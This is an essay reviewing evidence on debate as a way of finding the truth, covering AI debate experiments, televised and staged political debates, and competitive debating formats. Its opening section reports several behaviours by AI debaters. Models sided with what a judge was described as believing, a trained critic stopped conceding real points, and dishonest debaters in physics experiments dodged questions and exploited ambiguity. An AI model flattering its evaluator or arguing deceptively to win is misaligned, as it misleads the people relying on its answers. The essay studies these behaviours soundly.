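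### Which charges carry over to machines

The charge that skill wins regardless of the truth applies to AI debaters too, even though they debate in writing, without voice or stage presence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before an AI judge. When both debaters wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question, and OpenAI's o3 still won more than 70 percent of the time. By the test the *Euthydemus* suggests, these wins reflect the debater's ability more than the merits of either side.

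The judge's own opinions also affected the results. In these debates it chose the same side of a question about 84 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own and let the model choose a side, it often chose the judge's side. So letting AI systems choose their answers doesn't ensure that they will choose the ones they believe.

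All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, meaning the position they had taken consistently when asked beforehand. The 2025 paper counts this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The result supports Mill's preference for sincere opponents more directly, because the questions had no correct answers and a sincere debater can be wrong. However, another AI judge that compared single arguments found the insincere ones clearer and more relevant, so an argument can evidently read well and still fail to persuade.

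Speaking second was an advantage in five of the six pairings when the debaters took turns. The second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word, much like the side that the North Carolina judges heard last. Researchers can remedy this in AI debates, though not in live ones, by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge the arguments in either order. Carro and colleagues did both in their 2026 experiments.

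The objection about speed mostly doesn't apply when both sides have the same word limit and the judge can reread what they wrote. Without a limit, the objection applies to length instead, as early trials of debate training showed. There is less evidence on the objection about scripts. The 2023 debaters kept repeating quotations instead of answering, but they were much weaker than later models, and the later studies don't report how often debaters fail to address the point.

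The criticism that debate discourages concession applies most clearly to AI debaters. Many experiments forbid debaters to change their answer, and training can have the same effect without such a rule. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic they had told to attack.

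Self-persuasion has no obvious counterpart in the experiments without training, because arguing for a false answer doesn't change the model. Training does change it, and could make it better at winning but worse at finding the truth. That didn't happen on Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems, where the model that had to both write solutions and argue against them solved more problems at its peak than the model that only wrote them.

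## What political and staged debates do to their audiences

Elections and television debates about feminism have no known correct answers, unlike the questions in most AI experiments. Researchers can still measure what audiences learn, whether they change their minds, and how much of any change comes from delivery rather than content. Learning and persuasion can occur separately. A viewer may learn what both candidates would do about health care and still vote as she had planned, or she may switch sides because of a joke.

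### A mobile cinema in Sierra Leone

The best evidence that debates teach voters something comes from the 2012 parliamentary elections in Sierra Leone, where about 70 percent of adults couldn't read and fewer than one in ten owned a television. For *Debates* (2020), Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster worked with a media organisation that filmed candidates debating in 14 constituencies. A moderator asked the candidates the same questions and gave each of them two or three minutes to answer. In the five weeks before the vote, a mobile cinema showed the films near randomly chosen polling centres.

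On election day, voters from places with a screening knew more than voters from places without one. Seventeen percent knew roughly how much public money an MP controls, compared with 3 percent in places without a screening, and 29 percent could name the top spending priority of one major party's candidate, compared with 14 percent. They were also more likely to choose a candidate who shared their own top priority, by 9 percentage points on a base of 42.5 percent. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had moved to candidates they agreed with or had adopted the opinions of candidates they already liked.

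The screenings also affected votes. A panel of 25 people from government and civil society picked the best performer in each debate, and in official returns that candidate's vote share was 3.5 points higher where the debate had been screened. Because the panel was judging answers in a debate, this shows that good debaters gained votes, but not that they would have made better MPs.

Candidates also gave out more gifts and made more visits where voters had seen the films, which could have won some of those votes. Bidwell and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which people watched or listened alone on a tablet. Some saw the whole debate, some heard a radio-style summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications, and some saw a five-minute clip of the candidates chatting about their families and hobbies.

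People learned about equally well from the debate and the summary. They learned less overall from the clip, but as much about which candidate was better educated or more experienced as others learned from 45 minutes of debate. Only the full debate brought people's votes closer to their policy views. It also seemed to win votes for the best debater, but that estimate was only about one and a half times its standard error, so the effect could be due to chance.

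Voters may have learned mostly from hearing the candidates answer the same questions, rather than from hearing them oppose each other. Two separate interviews could also have offered those answers, but the researchers didn't test interviews.

The debates may also have changed how the winners behaved in office. The researchers had chosen the 14 constituencies at random from 28, and they followed all 28 winners. Each MP received about $11,000 a year for travel and local development, with hardly any supervision. Field teams looked for the clinics, roads and other projects that MPs said they had paid for. MPs who had debated had spent about 90 percent of the money on projects the teams could verify, against 36 percent for those who hadn't. The debaters also held about two public meetings in their constituencies, compared with one for the others, but were no more active in parliament.

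With only 28 MPs, these figures are very uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in spending runs from about -7 points to more than 100. If the effect is real, publicity probably explains it. All but one of the candidates had promised on film to spend at least some of the money on development, and the researchers told the winners how many thousands of voters had watched. A filmed promise with no opponent present might have worked just as well. The debates can't have improved conduct by electing better people, because no race was close enough for the screenings to change who won.

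### Fifty-six television debates

In richer countries, debates seem to have almost no lasting effect on votes. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Interviewers asked different people each day before an election how they meant to vote, then asked the same people afterwards how they had voted. Suppose 75 percent of those interviewed on a Monday vote as they said they would. If a debate on Tuesday helps people decide, that figure should jump among those interviewed on Wednesday.

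Le Pennec and Pons studied 56 debates in 31 elections and found no jump after debates in the share of voters who had made up their minds. Many voters were still open to persuasion, as between 17 and 29 percent decided in the last two months before the election. But an average debate raised the share of decided voters by at most half a percentage point, or about 3 percent of the total rise over those months. They found no effect among people who said they had watched, in close races, in the first debate of a campaign or for lesser-known candidates. The debates also had no detectable effect on voters' beliefs about the candidates, so there is little sign that voters learned anything lasting.

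This method would detect changes that comparing polls before and after a debate can miss. If a debate moves 5 percent of voters from left to right and another 5 percent from right to left, the polls stay the same even though 10 percent of voters have changed their minds. The method is less suited to brief changes. If someone favors a candidate for two days after a debate and then returns to their old choice, the match between intentions and votes gets worse, which could hide a lasting effect on someone else. The debates did slightly increase the daily movement in the candidates' predicted shares.

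If debates affect viewers only briefly, that would explain why laboratory studies often find large effects. Le Pennec and Pons cite an experiment by Fridkin and others in which 145 people watched the last American presidential debate of 2004 live and rated the candidates immediately afterward. The debate changed their ratings a great deal. Interviews held one to three days after a debate show no such change in how people intend to vote.

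The two sets of results are compatible. A farmer in Sierra Leone who had never heard the candidates speak could learn a lot from one film, whereas an American viewer has already had months of news, advertisements and discussions with relatives. Bidwell and colleagues also expect smaller and shorter effects where voters are better informed. This is partly reassuring for critics who worry about fluent speakers, because a polished performance on television seems unlikely to decide a national election, but it also means that the candidate with better arguments gains just as little from the debate.

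### Pictures, jokes and other people's laughter

According to a popular story, radio listeners thought Richard Nixon had won his first debate with John F. Kennedy in 1960, while television viewers preferred Kennedy. Even if that is true, the radio listeners may have leaned towards Nixon beforehand. In 2003 the political scientist James Druckman published an experiment that avoided this problem by having some members of a new audience watch the debate and others only listen to it. Bidwell and colleagues report that watching had stronger effects than listening.

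Both audiences heard the same words, so the pictures must have made the difference. The pictures didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since a viewer can see a candidate hesitate over an awkward question. A similar experiment used excerpts from the second 1984 debate between President Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Its 219 participants either watched the excerpts with sound, watched them without sound, listened to them or read them. All four groups rated Reagan higher, but his lead was greatest among those who watched without sound, who can't have been responding to his arguments.

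Viewers also respond to one another. Fein, Goethals and Kugler (2007), in *Social Influence on Political Judgments*, showed some people a complete presidential debate and others a version without the one-liners or without the audience's reaction to them. In these and two further experiments, audience reactions greatly changed how well viewers thought the candidates had done. *Steven Fein*, an online encyclopedia article and a weaker source, adds that most people who saw the complete 1984 debate thought Reagan had beaten Mondale. Cutting two of Reagan's jokes from the 90-minute debate eliminated that preference, and cutting only the audience's reaction to them had an even larger effect.

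Fein's explanation, in MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011), is that loud reactions make viewers think more people agree than actually do. Viewers who know little about arms control might sensibly look to others for guidance, but a laugh shows only that the line was funny.

The effect of laughter may be narrower than Fein's results suggest. Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024), in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, note that Fein's experiments with the Reagan debate didn't separate laughter from applause or from the moderator's reaction. They removed only the laughter from a critical news story about Reagan. Viewers then found him less warm but no less competent, and in a second experiment with older people, his perceived charisma didn't change.

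Some broadcasters make the audience's reaction visible with a "worm", a moving line that shows how a few dozen undecided viewers feel about what they are hearing. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, tested its influence during the last British election debate of 2010. They divided 150 students between two lecture theatres and added a fake worm to the live broadcast. In one room it favoured the prime minister, Gordon Brown, and in the other it favoured Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats. Afterwards they asked who had won:

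| Winner, according to viewers | Worm favoured Brown (%) | Worm favoured Clegg (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47 | 9 |
| Clegg | 35 | 79 |
| David Cameron | 13 | 4 |

Cameron won the debate according to large opinion polls, although the worm disfavoured him in both rooms. The worm also affected which leader the students wanted as prime minister and how they said they would vote. Only 13 percent of the students were sure that someone had tampered with the worm. Their earlier preferences still predicted their verdicts better than the worm did. For example, 75 percent of those who had favoured Clegg beforehand thought he had won.

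Davis and colleagues surveyed participants right after the debate, so the effect on votes may have faded within days, like other immediate reactions. Even a brief effect on who people think won matters, because the press reports who won. A fluent speaker can benefit both from making people in the hall laugh and from viewers at home hearing that laughter.

What viewers read and hear afterwards also affects what they take from a debate. PsyPost's *Media coverage influences value of presidential debates for viewers* describes an experiment in which people watched the same clip and then described the debate. Those who had read an article about policy mentioned the most policy reasons, followed by those who had read nothing, and then those who had read about the debate as a contest. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019), the political scientist Ethan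 Porter found that commentary changed viewers' opinions as much as the debate itself did, though not enough to change whom they supported.

Campaigns play down their candidate's chances before a debate so that they can celebrate a surprise victory afterward. Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, think this tactic usually fails because viewers who expect a weak performance tend to see one.

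### Votes before and after a debate

In some staged debates, the audience decides the winner. People vote for the motion, against it or undecided before the speeches, then vote again at the end. The side that gains more percentage points wins. The American series Open to Debate, formerly Intelligence Squared US, and the Canadian Munk Debates made this method well known.

Suppose the side that gains the most support wins the debate, and 60 percent of the audience begins in favour of the motion, 20 percent against and 20 percent undecided. If 62 percent end in favour and 38 percent against, the opponents win by 18 points to 2, although most of the audience still disagrees with them. This scoring rewards persuasion instead of prior popularity, so a speaker with an unpopular view can win even in front of a hostile audience.

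The totals don't show who moved. Perhaps only undecided people did, and nearly all of them joined the opponents. Or perhaps all the undecided people joined the supporters, while 18 of the original 60 percent changed sides. The debate would have changed far more firm opinions in the second case, but the totals would be the same. People on either side can also cheat. If 5 percent of the audience opposes the motion but claims to be undecided in the first vote, then votes against it in the second, the opponents gain five points without persuading anyone.

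A swing in the audience's vote is evidence that the winner was right only if true claims gain votes more often than false ones. If the right side made the larger gain in 60 of every 100 debates, someone who had thought both sides equally likely to be right should give the winner a 60 percent chance. If it did so in only 50, the vote would not be evidence for either side. Researchers can measure this rate for factual questions, but not for motions about abortion or the voting age. Carro and colleagues staged debates about science and technology, after which people gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. However, those debates were in writing, with equal word limits and no audience reactions to hear.

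The most detailed study of real audience votes comes from Denmark. Between 1975 and 1985 the national broadcaster staged 37 debates before 100 "jurors", a random sample of one town's citizens. Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, explain that each debater questioned three witnesses, whom the opponent then cross-examined. The jurors voted secretly on the issue itself, not on who had argued better, after the opening statements and again at the end.

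Gains were roughly proportional to the number of undecided jurors, so a ten-point swing is less impressive when 30 people start undecided than when ten do. The side that began in the minority made the larger gain as often as the side that began in the majority.

Kock and colleagues then looked for habits that distinguished winners from losers. These are some of the results from debates in which only one side had the feature, or one side had more of it:

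| Feature | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ended questioning on a point of their own | 19 | 2 |
| Used firm gestures to stress selected points | 13 | 2 |
| Stated the limits of their claim in closing | 12 | 3 |
| Had an intense gaze | 11 | 0 |
| Had a witness describe a relevant, weighty case first-hand | 9 | 2 |
| Got more laughs | 6 | 14 |
| Used more statistics | 4 | 7 |
| Closed with several separate reasons | 2 | 12 |
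| Spoke in a monotone | 1 | 10 |
| Appealed more to abstract principles | 0 | 10 |

The features that went with winning included both delivery and content. Kock and colleagues conclude that fair and thoughtful argument is likely to win such debates, a description that covers stating the limits of a claim but not an intense gaze. The result for separate reasons fits their view poorly, since five independent reasons usually support a claim better than one. But it suggests that a creationist who made dozens of claims might have done badly in this setting, where opponents could question the witnesses and jurors had to decide what they believed.

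Fein asked who had performed well, whereas the Danish jurors voted on the issue. This might explain why the Danish results for laughter seem to contradict Fein's, since a joke could impress an audience without persuading it.

These findings don't prove what causes votes to move. The three researchers classified the debaters themselves, mostly from recordings, and already knew who had won. They also examined dozens of features, so some patterns would have appeared by chance, though a record of 19 wins to 2 would do so only about once in 9,000 times. Having a strong case may also make a speaker gesture more confidently. Kock and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they don't know whether the jurors' new opinions lasted.

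### One against twenty

The current dispute over online and broadcast debates is mostly a matter of opinion, because writers on neither side have tested what viewers learn. Boyd reports that the YouTube channel Jubilee, which stages such debates, has more than 10 million subscribers and that its videos receive millions of views. One video sets a doctor against 20 supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and another sets the broadcaster Piers Morgan against 20 "woke liberals". Critics complain that the participants come unprepared and talk over one another.

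Yglesias, a political columnist, wrote about debate in July 2025 after watching the journalist Mehdi Hasan debate 20 far-right opponents for nearly two hours. He agrees with most of Hasan's politics and admires the performance, but says that clips of people winning debates have rarely persuaded him. He thinks debate is a competitive sport that resembles a useful activity but isn't one, and he generally turns down invitations to debate in this format. He also thinks most people can't defend their opinions well, whether or not they agree with you.

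A strong objection to the one-against-twenty format is that a skilled professional can beat most of the 20 from either side of an issue. Suppose that only one in 20 supporters of any cause can defend it well. A professional who faces 20 of them will meet about one serious opponent and beat the rest. Viewers who agree with the professional see that their opponents are ignorant, but not that their allies would have done just as badly. To find out whether the format favours a position or only the person in the middle, Jubilee could film a second episode in which an equally skilled opponent of Hasan's faces 20 of his supporters.

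Yglesias suspects that viewers overrate what they learn. The closest test of this is an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people became more confident without becoming more accurate after hearing from a single adviser, but not after a debate. However, that debate was written and took place between equally matched systems, so it has little in common with a Jubilee video. To test the suspicion directly, researchers could quiz viewers before and after the video, ask how much they thought they had learned, and compare them with people who spent the same two hours reading about the subject.

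CBS promises well-informed speakers and civil exchanges in its town hall debates. Its editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, defends the series by arguing that people can reach the truth only by speaking to one another. Even if she is right, her argument supports deliberation as much as debate. Some of the questions, such as "Does America need God?", are also too vague for anyone to say whether the audience got closer to the truth. Two speakers could disagree about that question all evening because one means that religion strengthens communities and the other means that the state should stay secular. Boyd's complaint about false balance also concerns the choice of questions, but vagueness would be a problem even if both sides deserved an equal hearing.

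Staged debates have defenders at universities. In autumn 2026 the Harvard law professor Randall Kennedy debated Steven Crowder, a conservative commentator with a large online following. Previn (2026) praises the event in *From Speech to Debate*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, where she discloses that Kennedy supervises her thesis. She argues that someone speaking to a friendly audience may never face an opposing view, whereas an opponent makes the speaker explain unclear words and defend hidden assumptions. She adds that debating someone doesn't mean endorsing them.

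Previn and Yglesias disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because she compares debate with giving a speech and he compares it with looking for the truth. A debate could easily be better than a speech and still be a poor way to find out who is right. Previn also says that debate helps both speakers and audiences refine their beliefs, but her reasons mostly concern the speaker who has to answer.

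Having an opponent doesn't guarantee that questions get answered either. The dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates got away with dodging awkward ones. Previn says the format forced Kennedy and Crowder to listen, react and clarify, but she gives no example of either man clarifying or correcting a claim. Anyone with a recording could check by listing the questions each man asked and marking the ones the other answered.

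## Competitive debating as practised

Judges in American policy debate list each team's points and check which ones the other team answered. An unanswered point normally counts as granted. The rule keeps the judge's opinions out of the result, because a judge who supplied a missing answer would be helping one side. It also gives each team a reason to make more points than the other can answer.

### A policy debate round

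In *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, the transcript of a talk, a former debater who by some estimates ranked in the top 20 in American high schools explains how a round works. The topic one season was whether the United States should substantially increase its economic or diplomatic engagement with China. The affirmative team has to propose a specific policy that fits the topic, and the negative team has to show that the policy would do more harm than good. Over a tournament, each team argues both sides. The former debater's affirmative proposal was to repeal the Wolf Amendment, which prevents the two countries from cooperating in space. A simplified round might go like this:

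| Speech | Minutes | What the speaker argues |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 8 | Poor cooperation could turn an accident in space into a nuclear war |
| Negative | 8 | China would steal technology, so cooperate on drug policy instead |
| Affirmative | 8 | American information security is good, and a drugs deal wouldn't help in space |
| Negative | 8 | China is very good at stealing technology |
| Negative | 5 | Tensions are lower than the affirmative team says |
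| Affirmative | 5 | Replies to both of the last two speeches |
| Negative | 5 | Reasons to vote negative |
| Affirmative | 5 | Reasons to vote affirmative |

An opponent asks questions for three minutes after each long speech, and each team has eight minutes of preparation time to use whenever it likes. Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the long speeches. Most rounds have a single judge, who is supposed to start with no opinion about what is true or good.

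In the middle of the round, the negative team speaks for 13 minutes and the affirmative team has five minutes to reply. Suppose the negative team makes 12 arguments that each take 40 seconds to answer at normal speed. A full reply would take eight minutes, so the affirmative speaker would have time to answer only seven arguments, leaving five unanswered. Debaters respond by talking faster, which they practise daily. Opponents can mostly follow, partly because teams email each other the evidence they are about to read.

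Debaters make some arguments only to use up the other team's time. The former debater invented an argument that communication is impossible because every message needs a confirmation, which itself needs a confirmation. It took 30 seconds to read, and a confused opponent might spend a minute answering it. A good team would say "obviously we can communicate" and move on after five seconds, so the trick works best against inexperienced opponents who can't tell which arguments will matter later.

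Teams can also hide an argument. The former debater would include one sentence saying that people enjoy failing to get what they want. If the other team missed it, the debater's side would announce in a later speech that their opponents had conceded the point and so couldn't really want their own policy to succeed. Debaters may be deliberately vague in the long speeches and explain themselves only when it is too late for a new reply. The dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments used ambiguity in much the same way.

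Treating silence as an admission makes sense when answering is easy, which is why Shin's arbitrator could draw conclusions from it. But a policy debater may be silent because they ran out of time or missed half a sentence, and neither is evidence about China.

### Files, clipped quotations and chosen judges

Policy debaters may prepare as much as they like, and the best spend about ten weeks of the summer at debate camps. They build large files of evidence to reuse from round to round. One file might contain evidence that Brexit will cause human extinction and evidence that it won't. Other sections answer particular authors, such as Steven Pinker, who says the world is getting better. ASCD's *Clash the World of Debate* describes policy debaters at a tournament in Washington lugging bins of evidence, while pupils in a shorter format could take in only a sheet of notes. According to America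 Magazine, companies also sell ready-made bundles of evidence.

The files usually contain arguments and answers to the common replies, so once opponents respond to those answers, debaters mostly have to think for themselves. The complaint that debaters read scripts instead of thinking therefore applies more to the opening speeches than to the end of a round.

Quotations can mislead. Debaters originally read out whole passages, then found they could save time by highlighting a few words and reading only those. An opposing team once accused the former debater's team of using an offensive word, "reservation". The opposing team's source had objected to the phrase "off the reservation", but the team had shrunk "off the" and highlighted only "reservation". The former debater's team didn't notice, even though the full text was there to check.

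Another common tactic is the kritik, a philosophical argument that attacks the other team's assumptions. A team might argue that engaging with China expands global capitalism, or that trying to prevent extinction is wrong because extinction would be good. Policy debaters do make concessions when conceding helps them. The extinction argument is odd, but it fits the rules well because the negative team can accept all of the affirmative team's factual claims and still win.

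The former debater used a kritik based on psychoanalysis in every round and reports winning 95 percent of the time. Since teams argue both sides, the same argument must have won both for and against closer ties with China. Those wins are no evidence about China policy, by the test drawn from the *Euthydemus*. They also don't show that the argument was unbeatable, since a team that good would have won most rounds with a different one.

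A judge can think an argument is stupid and still vote for it because the other team failed to answer it. Debaters also influence who judges them, because teams rank the available judges before a tournament and software assigns them judges they ranked highly where possible. Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate* describes a cycle in which debaters who liked critical theory became judges and advertised that preference, and younger debaters then learned the theory to win.

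### A British Parliamentary round

In a debate on whether to make voting compulsory, for example, four teams of two speakers, two teams on each side, learn the motion 15 minutes before the start. They then give eight seven-minute speeches, alternating between the sides.

1. The opening government team sets out the policy and argues that higher turnout would make parliament more representative. The opening opposition team attacks this and argues, say, that citizens have a right to stay at home. Each team's second speaker answers the other side and repairs their own case.
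2. The closing government team defends the same general position but must add something new, perhaps that parties would stop spending money on getting their supporters to the polls. The closing opposition team also needs a new argument.
3. The last speaker on each side summarises the debate and tries to show that their own team's contribution mattered most.

The judges discuss the round and rank the teams from first to fourth, so each team competes with the other team on its own side as well as with its opponents. This adds an obstacle to honesty. If a closing speaker realises that the main argument of their side's opening team is wrong, they can quietly emphasise another one, but openly agreeing with the other side would count against them.

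Debaters cannot bring a file on compulsory voting, but experienced ones have general arguments about rights or incentives that fit many motions. One commenter on a discussion of debating also noticed that the time limit favours familiar arguments over unfamiliar ones of equal merit, because a speaker can skip steps the judge has heard before.

At least in the Oxford Schools competition, judges no longer give separate marks for style. The competition's guidebook notes that its predecessor treated style, content and strategy as separate criteria. Gascon, who writes about the virtues of good arguers, says judges in practice pay little attention to manner and care mostly about a team's case and its responses. He thinks rhetorical skill is a legitimate part of arguing well if it doesn't get in the way of sound argument. By contrast, a policy debate textbook from the National Speech & Debate Association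 tells pupils that "command of the audience" will help them win rounds. Having some judges watch a round while others read the transcript would show how much delivery matters in either debate format.

The five charges apply unevenly to the two formats:

| Charge | Policy debate | British Parliamentary debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Moderate: judges track answers, but repetition and eloquence help | Stronger: there is little evidence to check, and judges are human |
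| Speed | Strong: unanswered points can decide a round | Weaker: judges imagine an ordinary voter, who couldn't follow very fast speech |
| Scripts | Strong in the opening speeches | Weak, apart from general arguments that fit many motions |
| Concession | Debaters concede when it helps them win | Debaters rarely back down, and must avoid undermining their own side |
| Self-persuasion | Plausible, but switching sides on one topic may reduce it | Measured at tournaments, with a modest effect |

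### The 2021 argument over a championship

In 2021 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, argued on their online forum about a debating championship on the movement's ideas. DL, one of the organisers, explained in *All of DL's Comments + Replies* that they had picked British Parliamentary debate because it is the most international format. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that the movement should encourage competitive debating at all.

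Habryka's main complaint is that debaters win by exploiting the instructions judges follow, which has little to do with working out whether an argument is sound. Nobody talked fast in his school debates, but teams argued about the rules of debate instead of the topic, relied on terrible studies that opponents could hardly challenge, and hid their real argument until the last minute. He thinks these problems come with the format and would be very hard to fix.

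He also rejects the excuse that debaters have too little time. A group of friends can make good progress on a complicated issue in an hour, he says, but an hour of competitive debate would probably leave them with worse beliefs than they started with. The comparison is fair because the people and the time are the same. The Tarragona experiment made a similar comparison and also favoured seeking agreement. But it didn't involve trained debaters, and the persuaders still learned a good deal, so it doesn't support the claim that debate leaves people with worse beliefs than before.

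DL replied that the championship was meant to introduce debaters to effective altruism, not to recommend debate as a way of finding the truth. That is a good defence of the event, but it doesn't answer Habryka's criticism of debate. The organiser addressed that criticism separately, conceding that many debates fail to settle the question but arguing that good teaching can prevent the bad habits that bad teaching can produce, and that debaters who want to win have to listen closely and learn about the world.

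A former British Parliamentary debater who had spent more time judging than speaking gave a more detailed reply. This judge's experience was that debating teaches people to:

- repeat an opponent's argument about as well as the opponent could;
- find strong arguments against their own beliefs, which committed socialists and free-marketeers often can't do when they start;
- identify the point on which a disagreement depends;
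- distrust the feeling of being convinced.

The last of these came from hearing better debaters argue convincingly for a claim and then others argue just as convincingly against it. This benefit depends on debate being a poor guide to the truth. Someone persuaded of both sides in one afternoon has good reason to check the evidence before trusting a fluent speaker. But the judge doubted that debating was the best way to learn any of this, and would advise most people to read about it instead.

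Habryka agreed that practising the best case for a view one rejects is useful, but worried that debaters come to see some merit in every position and stop thinking it is their job to decide which is right. The former judge described debaters as more focused in conversation and better at finding what would settle a question. Both were describing people they knew, so neither account shows which habit is more common.

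They also disagreed about whether evidence from one format applies to another. The former judge said the "ordinary intelligent voter" standard was hard to exploit, and that the only recent world championship final that came close to debating debate itself was about whether university debating did more harm than good. Habryka, who admitted knowing less about this format, watched four debates at double speed. He still thought his concerns were justified, because he saw a speaker use the audience's laughter to dismiss an opponent. Another viewer objected that a speaker got applause for attributing China's escape from poverty mainly to redistribution, when economic growth was the more obvious cause.

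Habryka found this more alarming than very fast speech, since anyone can see that a policy debater speaking that fast is playing a game. In *We're All High School Debaters Now*, the journalist Marcus (2026) writes that after judging a national tournament, he was similarly less worried about the teenagers than about the politicians and pundits who argue like them. The rules of competitive debate may do little harm as long as everyone remembers that it is a game.

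The former judge dismissed the idea that speakers end up believing what they say, because they know the organisers assign sides at random. But the evidence favours Habryka on this point, because the tournament experiment on self-persuasion found that debaters shifted slightly towards their assigned side.

The judge did accept three other criticisms. Debaters offer little evidence because they have only fifteen minutes to prepare, judges sometimes reward lines that please the crowd, and speakers rarely admit they are losing a point. Instead they say that even if the opponent is right, their side still wins. The judge thought debaters dropped this habit outside debates.

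The history of American school formats gives Habryka's view some support. In the 1980s the national association introduced Lincoln-Douglas debate to return the activity to common-sense questions about values, but very fast speech and kritiks spread there too. Public Forum debate followed in 2002, and America Magazine complains that speed has grown there as well. If fast speech wins rounds and former debaters become the judges, changing the format may only delay the problem. British Parliamentary debate has resisted these changes better, perhaps because secret motions make prepared files less useful and because its judging standard discourages speech that ordinary people couldn't follow.

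### Arguing a side one rejects

An older dispute was over whether it is honest to argue an assigned side. In 1954 the national topic for American college debaters was whether the United States should recognise the Communist government of China. The military and naval academies refused to let their students argue that it should, as did teachers' colleges in Nebraska. In *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957), Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, argued that a public statement is a public commitment. He thought students should study and discuss a question until they knew where they stood, and then argue only for that position.

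Defenders such as Nicholas Cripe, who coached college debaters, replied that a tournament speech is an exercise in argument, and that nobody present takes it as a statement of the speaker's beliefs. This is convincing for a classroom with one judge who knows the rules, but less so for an online clip, where viewers may not know that the speaker drew the side by lot.

Murphy's rule against insincere speech would also have made some views rare in debates. In 1954, few American students would have volunteered to argue in public that the United States should recognise Communist China, whatever they privately thought. The rule would have silenced that side on many campuses, while assigned sides gave timid students an excuse to argue it. Mill accepted assigned sides as second best for much the same reason.

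Modern defenders make the stronger claim that switching sides trains people to respect evidence. Steiner and Panetta call the practice essential to protecting democratic principles at a time when appeals to emotion often influence the public more than facts. They emphasise the repeated research that policy debate requires. But the clipped quotation about the word "reservation" came from the same kind of research. Students who research both sides may learn a great deal about a topic and also how to misuse a source.

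Arguing the other side doesn't necessarily moderate a debater's opinions. Boles (2026), in *Need advice on arguing hot topics productively?*, interviewed Seiji Aoki, a Harvard debater who had to argue against environmental protection at school and finished the year more certain of his pro-environment values. Aoki may have met the best objections and found good answers, as Mill would have wanted, or he may only have become quicker at answering objections. We would expect him to become more certain in either case, so we can't tell from his certainty which happened.

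Richard Ngo, a former debater, worries about that quickness. In *Speculations on improving debating*, he recalls several occasions when he dismissed a nagging doubt by thinking of a plausible reply that turned out to be wrong. He calls this an automatic rebuttal mode that debating ingrains. In American Parliamentary debate, the proposing team may choose its own motion as long as it isn't too obviously true to debate. Many teams choose motions close to that limit, but according to Ngo the opposing teams still win most of the time.

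If he is correct about those results, they are strong evidence that winning in this format depends little on being right. However, judges may partly be correcting for an unfair motion by rewarding opponents who argue a difficult case well.

Ngo also complains that debaters almost never look up the facts afterwards. A debate may show that a policy depends on how many people would move abroad to avoid a tax, but the teams go on to the next motion without finding out. Researchers could count how often debaters check a disputed claim within a week, and compare that with how often students do after discussing the same question in a seminar.

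### Anti-debating

In *Projects I'd like to see* (2017), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, complained that competitive debaters aim to defend a point of view rather than work out what is true. He wanted the movement's local groups to try "anti-debates", in which participants begin by stating what they actually think. *What Our Politics Needs Now* (Limberg and Barnes, 2019) quotes his scoring criteria, which include breadth of argument, understanding of the opposite view, an appropriate degree of belief and willingness to change one's mind.

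These criteria would remove the penalty for concession but create other problems. A participant could claim a more extreme opinion than they hold, then earn points for moving to their real one. A judge would also need to know roughly how strong the evidence is to tell whether someone's confidence is appropriate, and that is often what the judge hoped to learn from the exchange.

The EA Forum's *Competitive debating* page lists a 2018 reply by Tena Thau, who had debated in the British Parliamentary format. She doubts that a discussion is necessarily better at finding the truth because its participants aim at it. She argues that someone who has to defend a side may think of arguments that a neutral person never would, so everyone may leave with a fuller understanding. She adds that speakers have a reason to be clear because their opponents will twist a vague sentence.

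Thau also argues that debating made her more modest about politics, because she can immediately think of advantages and disadvantages of any policy. She concedes that debaters might become more modest than the evidence warrants, which is close to Habryka's worry. Her post deliberately leaves out harms, so while it is a good reason to test competitive debate against anti-debate, it can't show which is better.

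Her argument about unexpected ideas might justify assigning sides during preparation without justifying a contest afterwards. Teammates already share information, explore the issues together and deliberate about which arguments to use before a round, according to a chapter in *What do we know about the world?* (2013), edited by Gabrijela Kišiček and Igor Žagar. Some of what people credit to debating may come from those conversations.

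### What studies of debate training measure

Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned's 2023 study of policy debate in Boston's public schools is much better evidence than testimony. Most of the schools had many poor students. Pupils who joined a debate team improved their English language arts scores by 0.13 standard deviations, roughly two thirds of what an average ninth-grader learns in a year. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The gains were larger for analytical skills than for rote ones, and pupils who had been doing worst gained the most. Debaters were also more likely to finish school and go on to college.

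Schueler and Larned estimated the effect on test scores by comparing the same pupils' results before and after they joined. This deals with the most obvious selection effect, because if clever or talkative children are more likely to join, those traits affect both sets of scores and can't account for the change. But the method doesn't remove influences that begin when a pupil starts debating. A girl who decides at 15 to become a lawyer may join the debate team and start doing her homework in the same month. The estimates for college-going are more exposed to selection, because each pupil finishes school only once and has no earlier result to compare.

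The older evidence is broader but weaker. In 1999 the communication researcher Mike Allen and three colleagues combined studies of how communication training affects critical thinking. They found that students improved, and that forensics (competitive debate and public speaking) was associated with larger gains than communication classes. The result held both in studies that followed students over time and in studies that compared debaters with others at one time.

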